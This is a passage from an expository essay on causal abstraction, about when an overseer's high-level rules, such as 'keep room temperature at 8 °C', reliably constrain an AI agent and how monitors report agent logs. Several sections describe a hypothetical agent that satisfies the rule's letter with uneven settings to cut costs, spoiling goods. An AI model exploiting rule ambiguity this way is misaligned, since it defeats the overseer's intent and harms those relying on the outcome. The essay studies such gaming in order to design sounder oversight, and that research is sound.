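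This works well when the outcome changes gradually. Suppose the warmest goods must not exceed 8 °C, and the overseer predicts that their temperature equals the room's mean temperature. If ducts between the zones keep each zone within 1 °C of the mean, the prediction is off by at most 1 °C. The overseer can then order the agent to keep the mean below 7 °C, and no goods will get too warm. This rule causes some unnecessary cooling, since a uniform 7.5 °C would also have been harmless.

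The margin is useless in the original storeroom. The overseer's model predicts only S = 0 or S = 1, and a prediction of 0 lies more than 3/4 inside the permitted set only if the overseer is willing to lose three quarters of the goods. The rule that H must not exceed 8 already kept losses within that limit.

The ducts do not reduce this error. At (8.1, 8.1, 8.1, 7.7) the mean is still 8 and three quarters of the goods still spoil, so the worst-case error in S remains 3/4 even though the zones are nearly equal. The same building therefore has a small error if the overseer measures temperature but a large one if the overseer measures spoilage. The worst-case error also does not show that, with the ducts in place, all the mistakes occur when the mean is within 1 °C of the threshold. This is why a margin on the temperature removes them and a margin on S does not.

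### When only the average error is known

An average error gives a weaker guarantee. If an action's predicted outcome is at least m away from every forbidden state in every context, a forbidden outcome would require an error of at least m. Errors are never negative, so when their average is at most α, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of such an outcome by α/m. With an average error of 0.01 and a distance of 1/2, for example, the probability is at most 2%. If the overseer knows the threshold error for β = m, that error directly bounds the probability, often more tightly. The threshold error is zero for the steady model above.

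In the storeroom, averaging over the weather leaves the error at 3/4, because the setting (9, 9, 9, 5) spoils three quarters of the goods on both hot and cold days.

We get a smaller number if we average over interventions too. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) defines the error this way and uses it for high-level models that an algorithm learns from data. It proves that improving the training objective lowers a linear bound on the error, provided the learned mechanisms are Lipschitz, which means that the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. (Spoilage with a sharp threshold at 8 °C is not Lipschitz.)

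This average is a sensible measure of how well a model fits, but a poor basis for a rule. If an auditor tests the storeroom with a long list of settings, of which one in a hundred is (9, 9, 9, 5) and the rest are even, the average error is 0.0075, and by Markov's inequality at most 1% of the tests can be wrong by 3/4 or more. That bound holds for the auditor's list, but an agent that finds (9, 9, 9, 5) slightly cheaper will choose it every day, making the overseer's prediction wrong each time. A bound on the average error over interventions protects the overseer only if the agent picks its actions roughly as the auditor did. The same caution applies to the intervention distributions of Beckers and colleagues, which weight the ways of carrying out one high-level intervention by their probability.

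### How errors combine

Models usually reach an overseer after several people have simplified them. Suppose someone builds an exact high-level model, and the overseer then adopts a simpler version whose predictions differ from the exact model's by at most α. Beckers and colleagues prove that the simpler version has an abstraction error of at most α.

The error can grow when the steps are in the opposite order. If an engineer's low-level model is within α of the truth, and someone then abstracts that model exactly, the result can be wrong by up to kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ multiplies the difference between the engineer's outcomes and the true ones. If the engineer models only the zone temperatures and is wrong by 0.1 °C in every zone, the mean is also wrong by 0.1 °C, so k = 1. But if the model puts every zone at 8.0 °C when they are really at 8.1 °C, the share of zones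 above 8 °C is wrong by 1, so k = 10. An engineer who was wrong by only 0.01 °C could also get the share wrong by 1, with k = 100, so better thermometers make this error rarer but not smaller.

The overseer would know what to repair if every approximate abstraction split into an exact abstraction and an approximation. When the approximation comes second, the overseer can keep the vocabulary and correct the equations. This is impossible in the storeroom, because (8, 8, 8, 8) and (9, 9, 9, 5) have the same H but different S. S is always a multiple of 1/4, and even the best equation for predicting S from H has a worst-case error of 1/2. The overseer needs a different variable, such as the share of zones above 8 °C.

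The storeroom does split the other way. The overseer's model is an exact abstraction of a fictional storeroom in which all the goods spoil together once the mean exceeds 8 °C, which is a bad approximation of the real storeroom. Beckers and colleagues prove that such an intermediate low-level model exists whenever each high-level variable depends on its own group of low-level variables.

Without that condition, there may be no intermediate model. In one of their examples, A, B and C always have the same value when nobody intervenes, and the only interventions set A or B. The high-level model records whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C, and predicts that neither ever happens. That prediction can be exact only if B follows A whenever someone sets A and A follows B whenever someone sets B, which is impossible in a model without causal loops.

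With some measures of error, the total error along a chain of models can exceed the sum of the errors at each step. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) describe a room whose temperature depends on two air conditioners. The first simplification removes the influence of one unit, and the second removes the influence of the other. They measure error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With both units at the highest setting, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the total error is 1.52. The original model gives a 39% chance that the temperature is above its lowest level, while the final model gives 0.01%. They prove that the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the errors at both steps are arbitrarily small. A head office that checked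 its model only against the site manager's could therefore be badly wrong about the storeroom, even if the site manager had carefully checked their own model against the one below.

Rischel and Weichwald replace the divergence with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which reflects how much a single observation reveals about which of two distributions produced it. Under this distance, the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors of the individual steps. In the air-conditioner example, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37. They note that distances of the kind Beckers and colleagues use also have this property, provided that the maps between models never increase distances.

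Checking a single model piece by piece has a similar weakness. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves that a high-level model can be exactly right about the effects of X on Y and of Y on Z, and still be wrong about the effect of X on Z. For example, an overseer may know exactly how opening the door changes the temperature and how temperature spoils goods, but overlook that an open door also lets in damp, which spoils them too. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) therefore takes the largest error over every choice of causes and effects in the high-level model.

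### Choosing the distance

These numbers are defined only once someone chooses the distance, and Beckers and colleagues leave that choice to the user. In their example, researchers share a data set containing people's gender and height. A researcher who doesn't care about height can give it a weight of zero, and then even very inaccurate predictions of height don't count as errors.

When the model supports a rule, choosing the distance is a value judgement about which mistakes matter. In the El Niño model, someone has to decide whether mistaking El Niño for merely warm coastal water is as bad as mistaking it for La Niña, its cold counterpart. A fishing fleet and an insurer may disagree, so the same model could be accurate enough for one but not the other. The overseer's vocabulary also limits the choice. For example, no distance in S can give vaccines more weight than potatoes.

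A mathematical distance must also be symmetric, which doesn't suit rules very well. The predictions for (9, 9, 9, 5) and (8, 8, 8, 12) count as equally wrong, although the first is too optimistic and the second merely too pessimistic. Rischel and Weichwald point out that their framework would still work with an asymmetric measure.

They also object to having to choose a distance at all, because the choice forces modellers to decide how important the high-level variables are when they have only just invented them. If modellers do know what the model is for, they can judge it directly by the actions it recommends. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids the choice because it depends only on probabilities.

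This objection is reasonable when scientists are looking for a model with many uses. It is weaker for an overseer, who already has a purpose and wants a rule in order to avoid judging every action separately. The Jensen–Shannon distance would not help in the storeroom either. When both models make definite predictions, it equals 1 whenever they differ, so a miss of 0.1 °C counts as much as a miss of 50 °C and no margin is possible. An overseer who wants a margin has to decide which errors are large. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses simulations to examine whether a given measure then behaves as intended, which is partly an empirical question.

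### When the environment shifts

An average error also depends on the environment, meaning the probability distribution over contexts. If the overseer measured the error during a mild year, it may be different in a heatwave. Requiring agreement in every possible environment, as uniform transformations do, would solve this, but nobody can collect data from all of them. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) proposes requiring the abstraction to work only in environments within a chosen radius of the one in the data. The radius is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another.

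Their algorithm learns the abstraction map by alternating between two steps. First, an adversary shifts the recorded disturbances, within the radius, to maximize the abstraction error. Then the algorithm adjusts the map to reduce that error.

They prove that the worst average squared error within the radius is at most the average, over interventions, of

(e + r_H + s · r_L)²

where e is the error on the original data, r_H and r_L are the shifts allowed in the high-level and low-level disturbances, and s is the most that the map can stretch a low-level difference. As with k above, a map that magnifies small differences gives a weaker guarantee.

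A second theorem gives the radius needed to include the true environment with a given probability. With more than two low-level variables, this radius shrinks slowly as data accumulate. For example, with six variables, halving the radius takes about 64 times as many samples.

Felekis and colleagues tested the method by adding random noise to held-out data. The table gives the average abstraction error when the noise affected every sample, for real data from battery manufacturing and for images of coloured digits. The non-robust method is the same procedure with a radius of zero.

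| Method | Battery manufacturing | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | 320.2 | 22,200.7 |
| Best other rival | 357.4 | 470.7 |
| Robust, radius from the theorem | 297.2 | 215.0 |
| Robust, best-performing radius | 268.4 | 48.2 |

The robust method's improvement is large on the digits. On the battery data it is small compared with the standard deviations, which are around 150. On clean data from simple linear simulations, the non-robust method was slightly better, as expected, since the robust method is designed for the worst case.

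The results also depend heavily on the radius. In a simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, Felekis and colleagues corrupted the intervention map so that some low-level interventions were translated wrongly. With the radius from the theorem, the robust method had an error of 459.1, much worse than the non-robust method's 305.5. With the best radius, its error was 304.1, which is barely better. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers shifts in the environment, not wrong translations. But an overseer who doesn't know what will go wrong can't tell in advance which radius will be best.

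The method has two further limits for writing rules. It learns only linear maps, so it could find the mean temperature but not the share of zones above 8 °C. It also takes the worst case only over environments, because Felekis and colleagues average over interventions to keep the computation practical. A map learned this way could help the storeroom's overseer prepare for unusual weather, but it would help little with an agent that prefers uneven settings if those settings were rare in the training data.

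## One concept, many ways to satisfy it

An agent ordered to bring the storeroom to 8 °C can do it with four equal zones or with three warm zones and a cold one. A doctor's order to bring a patient's total cholesterol to a medium level is also ambiguous, because the total adds harmful LDL to protective HDL. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines work through a hypothetical case where each kind is either low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high. The patient's risk of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. With the frequencies they assume, the average risk in the population is about 0.48, so the same order can raise the risk by two thirds or cut it by four fifths.

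Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation (their word for an intervention) ambiguous if setting the variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect. Someone who asks how a medium total cholesterol affects the risk could be given both numbers, an average weighted by how likely each version seems, or "can't tell". A randomised trial instead produces a single figure that depends on how the trial's drugs happened to shift the two kinds of cholesterol, and nobody could detect this dependence from the results.

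Ignoring the ambiguity can also lead to errors. In the same example, HDL causes a second disease. Raising total cholesterol from low to high necessarily raises HDL, which increases the risk of that disease from 0.2 to 0.9. Yet a standard algorithm for inferring causes from data, which assumes that manipulations are unambiguous, finds that total cholesterol has no effect on the disease. An algorithm that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell", which is less informative but correct.

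A variable can be ambiguous for one outcome and not for another. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease depends only on the total. A medium total then gives a risk of 0.3 whichever kind is high, but its effect on the second disease still depends on the kind. Similarly, if all four coolers use the same power per degree, the room temperature H fixes the storeroom's electricity bill in any given weather, however uneven the zones are. An overseer could then safely write the rule in terms of H if the only goal were to limit the bill, but not if the goal were to protect the goods.

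### Intervention distributions

Beckers and colleagues argue that the worst case is often the wrong test of a concept, using the example of a thermostat set to 70 °F (21 °C). In the worst case, the heater could reach that average by superheating one corner of the room and freezing the rest, so "room temperature" would be a poor variable nearly everywhere. Yet people use it successfully every day without worrying about this. We usually know something about how a heater works. It may have a fan that circulates the air, for instance, which makes fairly even temperatures much more likely than a frozen room with one hot corner.

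They represent this knowledge with an intervention distribution. For each high-level intervention j, it gives the probability P(i | j) that someone who carries out j does so through the low-level intervention i. Every realisation of j must have a positive probability, and nothing else may. The abstraction error then becomes

error = max over j of Σ P(u) · P(i | j) · d( τ(Low(u, i)), High(σ(u), j) ),

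where the sum runs over all contexts u and all realisations i of j. As before, σ is the translation of contexts that makes the error smallest. The formula still takes the worst high-level intervention, but it averages over the ways of carrying it out.

Suppose the storeroom's human operators have set H to 8 for years. In 99% of cases they set every zone to 8 °C, and in the other 1% they chose (9, 9, 9, 5), perhaps to chill a delivery in zone 4. The uneven setting is as rare as in the auditor's tests, so the expected error for "set H to 8" is again 0.0075. An overseer who looked only at the worst case would reject a concept that had worked well for years.

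### When the agent chooses the realisation

Now an automated agent takes over, with orders to keep H at 8 and save money. When it is 20 °C outside, (8, 8, 8, 8) and (9, 9, 9, 5) both require a total of 48 degrees of cooling. If the cooler in zone 4 is the most efficient, the uneven setting is cheaper, and the agent will choose it every day. The expected error rises from 0.0075 to 0.75, although the building, the rule and the overseer's model have not changed.

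Using an intervention distribution assumes that the choice of realisation varies for reasons unrelated to the agent's goals. This is reasonable for a heater with a fan, because the physics of moving air determines the distribution. In the storeroom, the distribution only described the habits of the previous operators, which the agent has no reason to share.

How much worse things can get depends on how far the agent departs from the distribution that the overseer used to measure the error. Call that the reference distribution. Let p(i) be the probability it gives to realisation i, q(i) the probability that the agent picks i, and e(i) the error of i averaged over contexts. Suppose that the agent picks no realisation more than k times as often as the reference distribution does, so that q(i) ≤ k · p(i) for every i. Because errors are never negative,

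Σ q(i) · e(i) ≤ k · Σ p(i) · e(i) ≤ k · α,

where α is a bound on the expected error under the reference distribution. In the storeroom the agent always picks a setting that the operators chose 1% of the time, so k = 100, and the bound is 100 × 0.0075 = 0.75. This is exactly the error that occurs, so no better bound is possible from α and k alone.

The bound also shows why a small α is weak evidence of safety. If the operators had used the uneven setting only once in 10,000 times, α would have been 0.000075, a hundred times smaller. But k would have been 10,000, and the agent would still have spoiled three quarters of the goods. Rare realisations barely affect α, but an optimising agent can make k largest for them.

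An agent that can see the context can do harm without changing how often it takes each action overall. Suppose the storeroom holds goods on only one day in a hundred. Operators who choose the uneven setting at random 1% of the time produce an expected error of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.000075. An agent that chooses it on exactly the days with goods, perhaps because open doors make even cooling expensive during deliveries, also uses it 1% of the time, but its expected error is 0.0075. For an agent like this, q(i) ≤ k · p(i) has to hold separately in every context, because an overseer who compared only the overall frequencies would find no difference.

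Limiting how selective the agent can be keeps k small. For example, software could draw five settings at random from the reference distribution each day and let the agent pick the cheapest. The agent can use a setting only if it is drawn, and the probability of that is at most five times the setting's reference probability, so k is at most 5 in any weather. The uneven setting is drawn on 4.9% of days, which gives an expected error of 0.037. The agent loses most of the savings it could have found, because it can use a rare setting only on days when that setting is drawn. The reference distribution must also already be fairly safe.

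### Restricting the realisations

A fan takes away most of the agent's choice about how temperatures vary between zones. If circulation keeps every zone within 1 °C of the mean, the rule "H at most 7" protects all the goods, by the same margin argument as before. More generally, if no zone can differ from the mean by more than δ degrees, the rule must limit H to at most 8 − δ. The overseer doesn't have to foresee which uneven settings the agent might choose, or know how many zones there are.

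Writing the restriction into the rule is less attractive. To enforce "H at most 7, and no zone more than 1 °C from the mean", the overseer needs a reading from every zone. With those readings, the overseer could simply rule that no zone may exceed 8 °C, which also forbids less. For example, the longer rule excludes zone temperatures of (5, 5, 5, 8), which spoil nothing. Restricting the realisations is therefore most useful when the equipment enforces the restriction, as long as the agent can't switch off the fan.

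When doctors prescribe a particular drug instead of a target for total cholesterol, they restrict how the patient's cholesterol can change. If the drug always shifts HDL and LDL in the same way, its effect is no longer ambiguous. But the doctor then has to know about the drug, and a patient who could have done better on another one is worse off.

### Refining the concept

If the realisations of a concept all have the same effects, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) calls this requirement the abstract invariance condition. If two low-level states count as the same high-level state, the low-level equations must, in every context, turn them into results that also count as the same. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, apart from a technicality about low-level models that behave identically, some high-level model in the chosen vocabulary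 can be right about everything it describes, including interventions and counterfactuals, if and only if this condition holds.

In their simplified model of heart disease, total cholesterol fails the condition, but LDL − HDL satisfies it. The table shows why, with LDL and HDL each coded as 0 when low and 1 when high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | LDL − HDL | Risk in Xia and Bareinboim's model | Risk in Spirtes and Scheines's example |
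|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In Xia and Bareinboim's model, the two patients with a total of 1 have very different risks, whereas the two with a difference of 0 have the same risk. Only the combination of high LDL and low HDL raises the risk, so one could simplify further, and a doctor could safely write a rule against that combination. In the last column, all four combinations have different risks, so giving any two of them the same name loses information about heart disease. The only fully adequate concept in that case is the pair of measurements the doctor started with.

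*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) shows how to find adequate concepts from experiments, without an expert to propose them. Its method, causal feature learning, produced the El Niño states described earlier. The method puts two low-level causes in the same class if setting either one gives the same probability distribution over effects, and two low-level effects in the same class if every intervention on the cause makes them equally likely. These classes give the coarsest description that keeps all the information about what causes what.

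In the storeroom, the cause is the four zone temperatures and the effect is the spoilage in each zone. Two settings belong to the same class if the same zones are above 8 °C, which gives 16 classes. H doesn't match these classes. It separates (6, 6, 6, 6) from (7, 7, 7, 7), although neither has a zone above 8 °C, and merges (8, 8, 8, 8) with (9, 9, 9, 5), although only the second has zones above 8 °C. If the overseer cares only about the total share of spoiled goods S, the 16 classes shrink to five, one for each possible number of zones above the limit. These five classes are the values of W, the share of zones above 8 °C, which we earlier chose by hand. If zone 3 holds vaccines, the overseer can go back to the 16 classes, which still record whether goods in that zone spoil.

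Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on a simulated experiment with 100 neurons and 10,000 images. A horizontal bar in an image made half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire rhythmically with probability 0.8. The other half fired in a separate rhythm half the time, regardless of the image. The algorithm estimates how likely each recording is after each image, groups the images by their estimated effects and the recordings by their estimated causes, and merges groups that behave alike. It recovered the bars, the pulse and the relevant rhythm, whereas sorting the recordings by appearance would have split the true classes according to the irrelevant rhythm.

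The simulation also contains an ambiguous manipulation. After someone shows a vertical bar, the probability of a pulse is 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. Showing a vertical bar is therefore a well-defined cause of the rhythm but not of the pulse.

Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that refinement may produce classes barely coarser than the raw measurements, as in the last column of the table. Ignoring some effects to get coarser classes, as we did in going from 16 classes to five, doesn't usually help, because almost none of all possible systems has a well-defined cause and effect at a coarser level. The storeroom does because its zones work identically and S gives them equal weight. It is hard to say how often the same will be true of "harm" or "permission". Chalupka and colleagues think that scientists who discuss high-level causes assume there is more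 to a system than its low-level description, but they consider it an empirical question whether such causes exist to justify that assumption.

Experiments are expensive too, but records of undisturbed behaviour can reduce the number needed. Researchers can sort low-level causes into classes by the effects that accompany them in the records. In almost all systems, causes in the same class also have the same effects when someone sets them deliberately, even if a hidden common cause distorts the correlations. This result is the *causal coarsening* theorem, which *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) proved for images and Chalupka and colleagues generalised. Researchers then need to test only one member of each class and merge the classes whose results match. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins.

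*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) says the theorem shows that one can learn the classes from observational data instead of experiments. This is too strong, because only experiments show which of the recorded classes to merge. The records also have to contain the states in question. If the coolers have always worked evenly, the storeroom's records contain only even temperatures, which sort into "8 °C or below" and "above 8 °C". An overseer who learned a vocabulary from these records would end up with the same concept that fails, because nothing in them indicates which class (9, 9, 9, 5) belongs to.

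Finding the right concept doesn't guarantee the right model either. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, patients take a cancer drug in two doses, and "treated" means that they took both. The concept meets the invariance condition. But wealthy patients take both doses more often, and the drug helps only them. About 85% of the patients who take both doses recover, but only 50% would if everyone had to take both. A high-level model can match every recorded frequency and still predict that 85% would recover if everyone were treated.

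### Keeping a lossy concept

Few overseers can verify the invariance condition, and many will want to keep a familiar word even if the condition fails. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, extend the theory to cases where it fails. They treat a high-level action as a random draw from the low-level actions it could stand for, weighted by how often each occurs given its causes. They call the resulting high-level model a projected abstraction.

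Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to an approved claim with probability 0.9, and plan 2 with probability 0.1. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap. At company A, 40% of all customers have plan 1 and 10% have plan 2, so a customer with a cheap plan has plan 1 with probability 0.8. That customer's probability of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company B, the proportions for plans 1 and 2 are reversed, so the probability is 0.26.

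In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the choice of plan. Once the vocabulary merges plans 1 and 2, the company matters even when we know that a customer's plan is cheap, so the high-level model needs an extra arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows wherever a lossy concept hides a relevant difference. They prove that, under their reading of high-level actions, a high-level model built this way correctly answers every question one can ask in its vocabulary.

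In the storeroom, the corresponding variable is who runs the coolers. "Set H to 8" gives an expected spoilage of 0.0075 under the human operators and 0.75 under the agent. An overseer can keep the term "room temperature" by treating these as different interventions, but must then measure the agent's habits separately, and again whenever retraining or a change in electricity prices might alter them.

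This makes lossy concepts better suited to forecasting than to rules. An approval rate of 0.74 is a good estimate for company A's customers as long as its sales staff behave as they did before. If the company learns that customers now ask only for "a cheap plan", it can sell all of them plan 2, and the approval rate drops to 0.1 even though every customer gets what they asked for. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that the distribution over low-level actions can be chosen in many ways, and past frequencies are a natural default. But an agent with its own objectives partly chooses the distribution itself.

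The average can also differ from every individual case. With Spirtes and Scheines's frequencies, reading "a medium total" as an average gives a heart disease risk of about 0.61, but each patient with a medium total has a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8. A health ministry could use 0.61 to plan hospital beds, but a doctor who approved a treatment because 0.61 was acceptable would be approving a risk of 0.8 for some patients.

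### Learning the vocabulary from data

When nobody knows which concepts to propose, an algorithm can look for them. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar consider systems where many low-level variables influence one another through a few hidden factors, as groups of genes or neurons might. They prove that a model of the factors alone is a uniform transformation of the low-level model, so the two give matching results for interventions in every context. The factors are hard to find because different sets of them can account for the same data.

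Their solution is an anchor assumption, which requires each factor to have at least one low-level variable that influences only that factor, and at least one that only that factor influences. Nobody has to know which variables these are. If the assumption holds, the pattern of connections among the low-level variables determines how they connect to the factors, apart from the order in which the factors are listed.

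The values of the factors remain partly arbitrary, because replacing a factor with any invertible transformation of it changes nothing at the low level. If each factor is a weighted sum of low-level variables, only its scale and zero point are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the scale can be negative, so two runs of the algorithm could return the same factor with opposite signs. A rule to keep the factor below some threshold would then forbid in one run what it permitted in the other.

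In simulations where the assumptions held and at least part of the mechanism was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Saulus and colleagues also trained five small neural networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and used the algorithm to find three factors that summarise each network's 96 activations. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3. One learned factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships. Irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7 still scored lower, at most 0.14.

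The weak match may be a failure of the algorithm, or the networks may not check divisibility by 3 the way humans do. Saulus and colleagues suggest that a network could have learned a shortcut that works only for numbers up to one million. If so, the best vocabulary for predicting the network would include a variable that no human has a word for. An overseer could write a rule about that variable, but would have to find out by experiment what the rule permits. Saulus and colleagues leave experiments on controlling a network through the learned factors to future work. The algorithm must also be given the number of factors in advance.

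Discovery of this kind has no access to the overseer's purpose. In the storeroom, each zone's temperature affects only the goods in that zone, so a description using hidden factors would need a separate factor for each zone. W is a useful summary only because the overseer cares about the total share of spoiled goods, not which goods spoil, and the thermometers don't record that preference.

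## Rules over sequences of actions

An overseer may think of "deliver this shipment" as one action, but the driver has to choose roads, unload a crate and get a signature. A rule about the delivery has to hold for the whole sequence, whereas the abstractions described so far compare the results of one intervention at a time. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) develops a counterpart of τ-abstraction for agents that carry out plans.

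They describe the agent in two theories, one high-level and one low-level. Each theory specifies what holds at the start, when each action is possible and what each action changes. A refinement mapping sends each high-level action to a low-level program, which may leave some choices to the agent, and each high-level condition to a low-level formula.

In their example, a driver takes shipment 123 from a warehouse to a café. Route A leads from the warehouse to a junction, and routes B and C lead from the junction to the café.

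| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| Take route A | Take a road to L1, then a road from L1 to the junction |
| Take route B | Take a road to L3, then a road from L3 to the café |
| Take route C | Take a road to L4, then a road from L4 to the café |
| Deliver | Unload, then get a signature |
| "Priority" | The weather is bad or the shipment is express |
| "Delivered" | The shipment is unloaded and signed for |

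In the high-level theory, priority shipments can't take route B. In the low-level theory, this is because nobody can take a road to L3 in bad weather or with an express shipment.

### Sound and complete abstraction

The two levels agree if a bisimulation links them. A bisimulation pairs high-level situations with low-level situations that match them, and the situations must still match after every action. Two situations match if every high-level condition is true in the high-level situation exactly when its translation is true in the low-level one. If a high-level action is possible, the agent must be able to complete the low-level program for that action and reach another matched pair. Conversely, whenever the agent can complete the program, the high-level action must be possible, and the resulting situations must match.

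A theory can leave facts open, so several possible worlds may fit it. The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every world that fits the low-level theory has a bisimilar partner that fits the high-level one. It is a complete abstraction if every world that fits the high-level theory has a bisimilar partner that fits the low-level one. The theorems of Banihashemi and colleagues allow an overseer to draw these conclusions about a plan:

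| Abstraction | What one theory proves | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | High level: the plan is possible and achieves X | The agent can complete the plan, and every completed way of doing so achieves X |
| Sound | High level: the plan can't lead to X | No completed way of carrying it out leads to X |
| Complete | Low level: some way of carrying out the plan achieves X | The high-level theory also proves that the plan achieves X |
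| Complete | Low level: no way of carrying out the plan leads to X | The high-level theory also rules X out |

In the example, the high-level theory proves that the driver can deliver the shipment by taking route A and then route C. The abstraction is sound, so the driver can pick any available roads that fit this plan. It isn't complete, because the high-level theory doesn't include whether shipment 123 has priority, so route B might still work according to that theory. The low-level theory includes the fact that the shipment is express, which rules out route B. Adding the missing fact and a full list of routes to the high-level theory makes the abstraction complete as well.

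Getting a job done requires only one way of carrying out the plan that works, but a prohibition requires every way to be harmless, because the agent chooses among them. Soundness meets this requirement because all completed ways of carrying out a plan then satisfy the same high-level conditions.

Completeness alone does not guarantee that every way of obeying a rule is harmless. Suppose the storeroom's engineers don't know whether the four dials are linked, and the overseer's theory assumes that they are. "Bring the room to 8 °C" stands for any available setting with that mean, and "the goods are safe" means that no zone is above 8 °C. The theory is complete because it fits the possible building with linked dials. It proves that the action keeps the goods safe, and (8, 8, 8, 8) does so in either building. But if the dials are separate, the agent can also choose (9, 9, 9, 5), which has the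 same mean but puts three zones above 8 °C. The theory is therefore unsound, and the overseer has learned only that some way of obeying is harmless.

### What happens along the way

Even a sound abstraction compares the two levels only when a high-level action is complete. Suppose the overseer rules that the shipment must never be at L1. Every driver who takes route A passes through L1, but the high-level theory, given a full list of routes, implies that the shipment is never there, because every route starts and ends at the warehouse, the junction or the café. For the rule to cover the whole trip, the overseer must either split route A into two actions or check the states in between.

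The guarantee also does not cover unfinished actions. A driver who unloads the shipment and leaves without a signature has not completed a delivery, so soundness implies nothing about the state of the shipment at that point.

### Reporting what the agent did

A monitor has to translate in the other direction, from a log of low-level actions to a report in the overseer's terms. The log may have more than one reading. If "inspect the goods" and "pack an order" can each consist of opening a crate, a log that shows only an opened crate fits both. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that a log made up of complete high-level actions has exactly one reading if three conditions hold:

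- A complete run of one high-level action is never a run of a different one, or the beginning of such a run.
- Nobody can extend a complete run into a longer run of the same action.
- Every run contains at least one low-level action.

If the driver takes a road to L1 and then another to the junction, the monitor can report "took route A". It can also report that the shipment is now at the junction and that delivery can't be the next action. This assumes complete information at the low level. Otherwise, how to interpret the driver's actions may depend on facts the monitor doesn't have.

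The conditions don't guarantee that every log can be fully translated into high-level actions. That also requires everything the agent can do to be part of some high-level action, finished or unfinished. The delivery example doesn't meet this requirement, because its low-level theory allows the driver to unload the same shipment twice, but in the program for "deliver" a signature has to follow the first unloading. The monitor reports the longest initial part of the log that it can translate, so after a second unloading its report ends with the arrival at the café, whatever the driver does next. To an overseer who reads only the report, the driver would appear inactive. It would be safer to check the log when the report stops growing.

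### When the environment can interfere

So far the agent has controlled the outcome of its actions, but outcomes can also depend on the environment, as when a driver gets a flat tyre. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) splits each action into the agent's part and the environment's reaction. A weak plan reaches its goal under some of the environment's possible reactions, and a strong plan reaches it under all of them.

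In their example, a car has to get from location 11 to location 13. The short way goes through location 12, which has no spare tyre, so it is only a weak plan. A longer way through locations 21, 31 and 22 has a spare at every stop, and gives a strong plan. (The strategy as printed drives only to places with a spare, so it would wait forever at location 22, because the destination has none. Exempting the destination fixes it.)

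Banihashemi and colleagues prove that a weak high-level plan always has a weak low-level refinement. They also prove that a strong plan has a strong refinement if the agent can always complete each high-level action, whatever the environment does. Their definitions further imply that a strong plan succeeds in every way the agent can complete it, because every completed low-level run counts as some reaction at the high level and a strong plan succeeds against all reactions. Prohibitions seem to need this stronger result, since the theorems guarantee only one good refinement.

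The overseer can use this to handle an ambiguous concept. The high-level theory can give "bring the room to 8 °C" two possible reactions, "the goods keep" and "some goods spoil", with uneven settings included in the second. The theory then models the agent's choice of setting as if it were outside the agent's control, so no strong plan for protecting the goods can rely on that action. This also rules out the harmless even settings, unless the vocabulary has a separate action for them.

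Someone still has to write the high-level theory. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave GPT-4o a detailed theory and a purpose in plain English, and asked it for a simpler theory. It made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more when it had to merge alternative actions or sequences of actions, and it handled actions better than the conditions that go with them. Newer models would probably do better, but they didn't ask GPT-4o for a refinement mapping, which is needed to check whether a theory is sound.

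### Learning agents and long horizons

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. A state abstraction groups states together so that the agent treats all states in a group alike. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) says an abstraction should preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn and construct, and reduce the time needed for planning or learning. Near-optimal behaviour earns close to the highest possible reward, so the first criterion covers a rule only if the reward reflects it.

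Small errors can add up over a long plan. Suppose a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its size, with γ = 0.99, and that grouping states makes the agent's estimate of each step's reward wrong by up to 0.01. Even if the agent predicts everything else correctly, its estimate of the total can be wrong by

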